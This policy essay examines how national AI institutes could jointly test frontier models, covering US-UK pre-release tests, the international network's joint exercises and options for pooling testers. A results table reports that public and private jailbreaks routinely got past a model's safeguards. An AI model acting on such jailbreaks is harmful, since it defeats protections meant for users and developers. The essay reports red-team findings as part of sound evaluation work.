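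If a model solves only ten of 100 virology problems, a partner can often learn why by reading the transcripts, but not from the score alone. For that reason, sharing transcripts probably builds more trust between institutes than sharing anything else in the table, and partners should be willing to send people abroad to read them.

Intelligence services customarily share sensitive findings on the condthat the receiving government not pass them on without the sender's consent. Institutes could easily adopt the same rule. Contracts with developers are often a bigger obstacle, because an institute that has promised to keep a company's information confidential cannot share it with an ally unless the contract allows it. Some developers may not object to such sharing. According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Microsoft has agreements with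 both CAISI and UK AISI and plans to share testing methods through the international network of institutes. Both contracts could allow the two institutes to exchange results about Microsoft's models.

A partner with no access to a model can learn something about it by sending test questions to an institute that has access. This works well for a fixed set of questions but badly for a long cyber test, where the testers have to watch the model and adjust the set-up. Sending the questions also reveals them to another government. If the host country has barred the partner from using the model, it may not let the institute share the scores.

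### The US-UK agreement and the first joint tests

Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would work together. The UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), says the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, do joint research, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which gives developers a say, through their contracts, in what the two governments tell each other.

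The institutes soon went further than the memorandum required by testing two models before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch and published them four weeks after. The table shows the main results from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by UK AISI and US AISI (CAISI's predecessor). The best comparison model's score is in brackets.

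| Field | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts; better with specialist software, at times above them | Not published |
| Cyber | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks in a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to AI models (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
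| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The second model was OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. This time the institutes tested biology, cyber skills and software development but not safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Both teams had to adapt their software because of problems with the model's tool use and answer formatting. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 45 per cent of the American cyber challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. On the British tasks, it solved 79 per cent of those at technical non-expert level, compared with 90 per cent for another model, and tied with the best comparison model at 46 per cent on apprentice-level tasks.

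The two countries' cyber results differed for both models. Sonnet was slightly behind the best comparison model on the American tests but ahead on the British ones, while o1 was ahead on the American tests and level or behind on the British ones. Some of this may be chance, since Sonnet's gap on the American tests was one challenge out of 40. The two institutes also used different tasks. But a government with only one set of results would have formed a different impression of each model, which is a good argument for having a second team.

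Neither institute repeated the other's tests, which was also a weakness of the design because nobody could tell whether the differences in results came from the tasks, the software or luck. A joint test should include both separate tests and a sample of repeated tasks, since running separate tests lets partners test more in the few days available, but repeating tasks is the only way to find out whether a partner's results are reliable.

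The o1 test also showed how a civilian institute can use secret knowledge without sharing it. Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts of the American tests and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. An ally could receive those judgments without learning what the specialists knew about real attackers.

Neither report was meant to determine whether a model should be released. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that a longer test with more resources would have supported firmer conclusions. They also withheld UK AISI's biology results, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' findings in the field where a mistake could be most serious.

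### What happened when several institutes ran the same test

The international network of institutes has published three joint exercises on how to test models. Their results were not meant to inform a release decision.

The first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. On a test of school mathematics problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9 per cent, Britain at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4, although all three used the same general method. After exchanging code and logs, they found that the differences came from how their programs read the model's answers and how long they let it reason. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

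A programming detail had made the model appear to fail about 10 per cent of the problems instead of 4 per cent. If Singapore had been the only tester and had briefed the others, nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

Scores on a reading test varied more. The American team gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5. The scores differed because the teams had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, not because anyone had made a mistake, and the American score was closer to what a determined user could achieve. When partners get different results on a capability test, they should therefore usually start by examining how the team with the higher score got it.

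Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. Together, the members tested whether models followed safety rules in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten, and each member checked the answers in the languages it knew. The reviewers found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A small partner that knows one of these languages can do this checking better than a richer partner that doesn't.

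The cyber part of the exercise combined 40 public hacking tasks with a test set that France had developed. Britain ran both, and Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts beforehand and using Inspect saved time that the teams had spent reconciling their results in the pilot. This matters when testers have only a week or two with a model.

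The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States, which had helped to lead the pilot, is not listed.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. One AI grader disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases, and the other in about 28 per cent. The AI graders were too lenient in most languages.

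Britain led the cyber part, and the way the work was divided is the best model so far for a joint test. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran the same hacking tasks with identical settings to check that their systems produced consistent results. Each then changed different settings, such as the number of attempts or the agent's tools. Several institutes, including Canada's, Kenya's and South Korea's, read the transcripts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but a reader who saw only the scores would not have known about the faults.

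In 2025, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but newer models make good use of far larger limits. Partners should agree on settings before each new test, since last year's may no longer bring out what a model can do.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from checking answers to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model. The study relies on published accounts, so it may miss unreported work, and it leaves open whether Kenya could have repeated the test by itself. Still, the study is convincing in its main argument that a country can contribute a great deal to an evaluation without gaining the ability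 to carry one out, and that it will depend on others as long as they control the models, the computing and the right to publish.

The network has since concentrated on the science of measurement. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 it completed its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of tests, comparable settings, elicitation and the logs that testers should keep. The United States is still a member. The network's wide membership suits it to writing guides but would make it a poor place to discuss an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities.

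### Britain's offer to France, Germany and Canada

In April 2026, after UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. She offered to work on AI security with other "middle powers", naming France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

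Canada has gone furthest towards accepting. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises more information sharing about frontier risks. The text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* adds that sensitive reports may be sent through Five Eyes channels, which the two countries share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They also want compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices. On joint testing, they promise only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities" and staff exchanges.

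Germany could not yet take on a share of the testing. Its National Security Council decided in June to create an institute, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the German technology industry's association wants it to follow the British model as closely as possible. In September four cities were still competing to host it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that the government also had to settle the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what would happen if its researchers discovered a serious risk. Partners need to know how Germany would handle such a discovery before they send it any secret findings.

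France already has an evaluation institute and contributed its own cyber tests to the 2025 exercise. The institute sensibly advises testers with little money to start by identifying the decision their work will inform and which results would change it. But France and Germany, two of the three countries Kendall named, are outside the Five Eyes, so they cannot use the channel that Britain and Canada have chosen for sensitive reports. Britain would need separate arrangements with each.

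Other agreements are broader but commit their members to less. Britain and Norway agreed in November to share good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. That month, Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in which ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor Google had signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

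Britain was not among those first six signatories. It also did not join an earlier statement on controlling frontier models by 20 countries and the EU, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out. It may have wanted to avoid offending Washington while it was negotiating over access to new models. Britain has the strongest testing institute among the middle powers but has so far offered its partners more advice than joint work.

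### Who should belong to the coalition

Zelikow and colleagues proposed a small group for the dangerous work and wider groups for everything else. The small group would begin with the American and British institutes and add other countries later. Its members would need the skills and security the work requires. The paper calls this a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able".

The next circle would include the wider community of AI institutes and the countries that supply chips and other computing equipment, which might agree on common safeguards. China could join the suppliers' group without seeing any of the small circle's work. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to nuclear policy, where allies that plan their defence together also belong to a larger group of nuclear suppliers. An even wider circle would share scientific findings with the rest of the world, as the panel behind the International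 AI Safety Report already does.

The paper warns against simply turning the Five Eyes into the small circle. That alliance grew out of the Second World War and exists to collect signals intelligence, which has little to do with a country's ability to test AI models. But its members have long experience of keeping one another's secrets and dealing with spies, and the paper suggests learning from that. The warning still seems right, because a Five Eyes coalition would include New Zealand, which does not belong to the network of institutes, and leave out France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have all taken part in joint tests. The British-Canadian agreement uses the alliance sensibly, as a secure way to send reports.

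Zelikow and colleagues also review the disputes over sharing nuclear secrets between 1942 and 1963. The United States and Britain worked closely together at first, fell out and later repaired the relationship. The next difficult question was whether to share with France and West Germany. President Eisenhower moved towards more sharing, but President Kennedy retreated from it. Those decisions, along with choices made by West Germany and Japan, led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

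The paper draws few detailed lessons from this history and gives too little attention to the break with Britain. British scientists helped build the wartime bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958. Neither Britain's contribution nor an understanding between wartime leaders protected its access to the work. A partner in an AI coalition should therefore want its rights in writing, if possible with the support of Congress.

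The paper recognised limits to the comparison. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas companies control frontier models. The paper also said it was too early to divide countries formally into those with advanced AI and those without.

A harder question in 2026 is whether the United States should be in the small group of partners. At a June meeting in Ottawa, some participants wanted an authority separate from both the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

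A testing coalition without the United States would have few frontier models to test before release, but one that depended on the United States for everything could stop working after a single order from Washington. The partners can therefore make two arrangements, one that includes the United States for testing unreleased models and a separate one among the other members covering methods, test sets, ranges and open-weight models. The second could continue if the United States withdrew.

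### Four ways to organise the work

Partners could let one institute do all the testing and brief the rest, or give each institute a field to lead. Each partner could instead test models at home and accept the others' results, which is known as mutual recognition. Partners could also build a facility they own together.

| Design | Cost | Speed | Resilience | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead institute | Lowest | Fast; one team deals with the developer | Poor; everything stops if the lead loses access | The others have to take its word |
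| Specialisation by field | Low | Fast; teams work at the same time | Moderate; losing a partner weakens some fields | Each partner depends on others in most fields |
| Mutual recognition | High; each testing member needs a complete team | Slow to agree, quick afterwards | Good; another member can take over | Members have to inspect one another's work |
| Joint facility | High at first, then shared | Slow to build, quick afterwards | Depends on the country that hosts it | Strong; everyone's staff see the same evidence |

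A single lead institute is best for a group that is just starting, provided the other members send people to work there and learn how it runs its tests. Britain already has an institute that could do the job. However, the pilot exercise showed how easily a good team can report a wrong score. The lead institute could also stop producing results. In 2026, CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments in June, and UK AISI reportedly lost access to some new models in September.

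Specialisation makes better use of scarce experts. One country might lead the testing on cyberattacks and another the testing on biology, with a small team elsewhere checking each country's work. The AI Security Institute once described three tiers of testing that would suit this arrangement. Automated tests take a few days, standard tests with some expert work take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests take several weeks. The checking team could run the automated tests itself and read the transcripts from the longer ones, so checking need not delay the result by much.

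Mutual recognition has a precedent in the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national authority issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to accept these certificates, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the tests in every market. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. The issuing authorities periodically review one another's work, and AI institutes would need to do the same.

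The arrangement has become narrower. Members used to recognise certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. Since 2014 they have had to recognise them only up to the second level, unless the laboratory tested the product against detailed requirements that the members wrote together. They may also refuse to rely on a certificate when a product will protect classified information. Governments with years of experience of one another's laboratories therefore reduced their commitment to accept the results of deeper tests, which matter most for frontier AI.

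Such a system would be even harder to apply to AI. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product and can take many months to obtain, while a developer may change a model within weeks. The certificate also confirms that a product meets fixed requirements, and no such requirements exist for a safe frontier model. Even the definition of a harmful request varies, and US AISI and UK AISI note in their report on Sonnet that acceptable uses of a model differ between jurisdictions, including their own.

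Partners could accept each other's test results and still judge the risk for themselves. One government could accept another's finding that a model took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and then decide how dangerous that was. Partners should begin with automated cyber tests whose settings they have agreed on. Safeguard tests and expert judgements about biology would have to wait until the institutes had compared their results on several models.

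A joint facility would come closest to the enterprise that Zelikow and colleagues had in mind, which could operate in several countries. Staff from every member would see the same transcripts and discuss them in person. The members would have to decide whose law applied, who could classify a finding and who paid if a test harmed someone. A facility would not solve the access problem, because the US government could lock out foreign staff from a site in the United States with an order like the one in June, or tell developers not to supply a site elsewhere. Partners would do better to use a joint site first for expensive cyber ranges and for experiments on open-weight models.

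Specialisation with independent checking is the most practical of the four options for the next few years. It costs much less than mutual recognition and does not require a new treaty or building. Numbers make it easier to judge how well it would survive the loss of a partner.

### Five partners and 46 people

Suppose five countries want to test frontier models in cyber, biology, chemistry and the behaviour of AI agents. If each keeps six specialists in every field, they need 120 people in total.

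5 countries × 4 fields × 6 people = 120

Suppose the partners divide the work. Each field has a lead team of six in one country and a checking team of three in another. Every country also keeps two expert readers, who study the transcripts and explain the results to their ministers.

(4 lead teams × 6) + (4 checking teams × 3) + (5 countries × 2 readers) = 46

At the $250,000 per specialist assumed earlier, the yearly cost falls from $30 million to $11.5 million. These figures exclude support staff, computing and travel, and the partners would need extra people to coordinate the work. The total is still modest for five governments. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers pool the cost of developing frontier AI, which would be far more expensive than testing it.

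Dividing the work saves effort, but even when everything goes well, it can leave some partners unable to run the tests themselves. Suppose there are five countries, A to E. A leads on cyber and checks biology, B leads on biology and checks chemistry, C leads on chemistry and checks behaviour, and D leads on behaviour and checks cyber. E has only its two readers, who can question a result, but like Kenya in the network's exercises, E does not run the models. The partners should rotate the checking teams every few years, or E will never learn how to run them.

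If country A loses access to new models, the effects are uneven.

| Field | People able to test before | People able to test after | What the partners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 6 lead, 3 checking | 3 checking | The lead team, and any independent check |
| Biology | 6 lead, 3 checking | 6 lead | The independent check |
| Chemistry | 6 lead, 3 checking | No change | Nothing |
| Agent behaviour | 6 lead, 3 checking | No change | Nothing |

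Only nine of the 36 testers have lost access, but half the fields no longer have a second opinion, and cyber has lost two-thirds of its testers. If the partners had not pooled their work, each field would still have 24 specialists testing.

D's three cyber specialists could just manage to continue testing. On the earlier staffing assumptions, testing eight releases would take 96 of their 120 working weeks a year, but they could test only one model at a time. They would also need copies of A's cyber ranges and enough practice to run them. If A had kept the ranges on its own machines and then left the coalition, D would have the staff and a model but nothing suitable to test it on.

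If A has lost its access to models but remains in the coalition, its six specialists can still build ranges and advise D. They may also be able to read D's transcripts, unless the order that cut off A forbids it. The partners' agreement should therefore deal with losing access separately from leaving the coalition.

The outcome is much worse if A is the host country and cuts off its four partners. Only A's own teams can then test new models, which leaves six people for cyber, three for biology, and nobody for chemistry or the behaviour of agents. A has therefore deprived itself of half its testing. Without pooling, it would have kept all 24 of its own specialists.

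This gives a host country a reason to hesitate before excluding its partners, which Britain lacked in September. It also gives the host a reason to refuse this division of labour. The United States would probably insist on keeping its own small team in every field, and the other partners should accept that as long as American agencies use their results.

The partners can protect themselves fairly cheaply against the more ordinary loss of a single member. Doubling each checking team to six people would bring the total to 58 and add $3 million a year. Either team in a field could then handle two models at once. Each lead team should keep an up-to-date copy of its tests with the checking team, and once a year the checking team should run a complete evaluation without the lead team's help.
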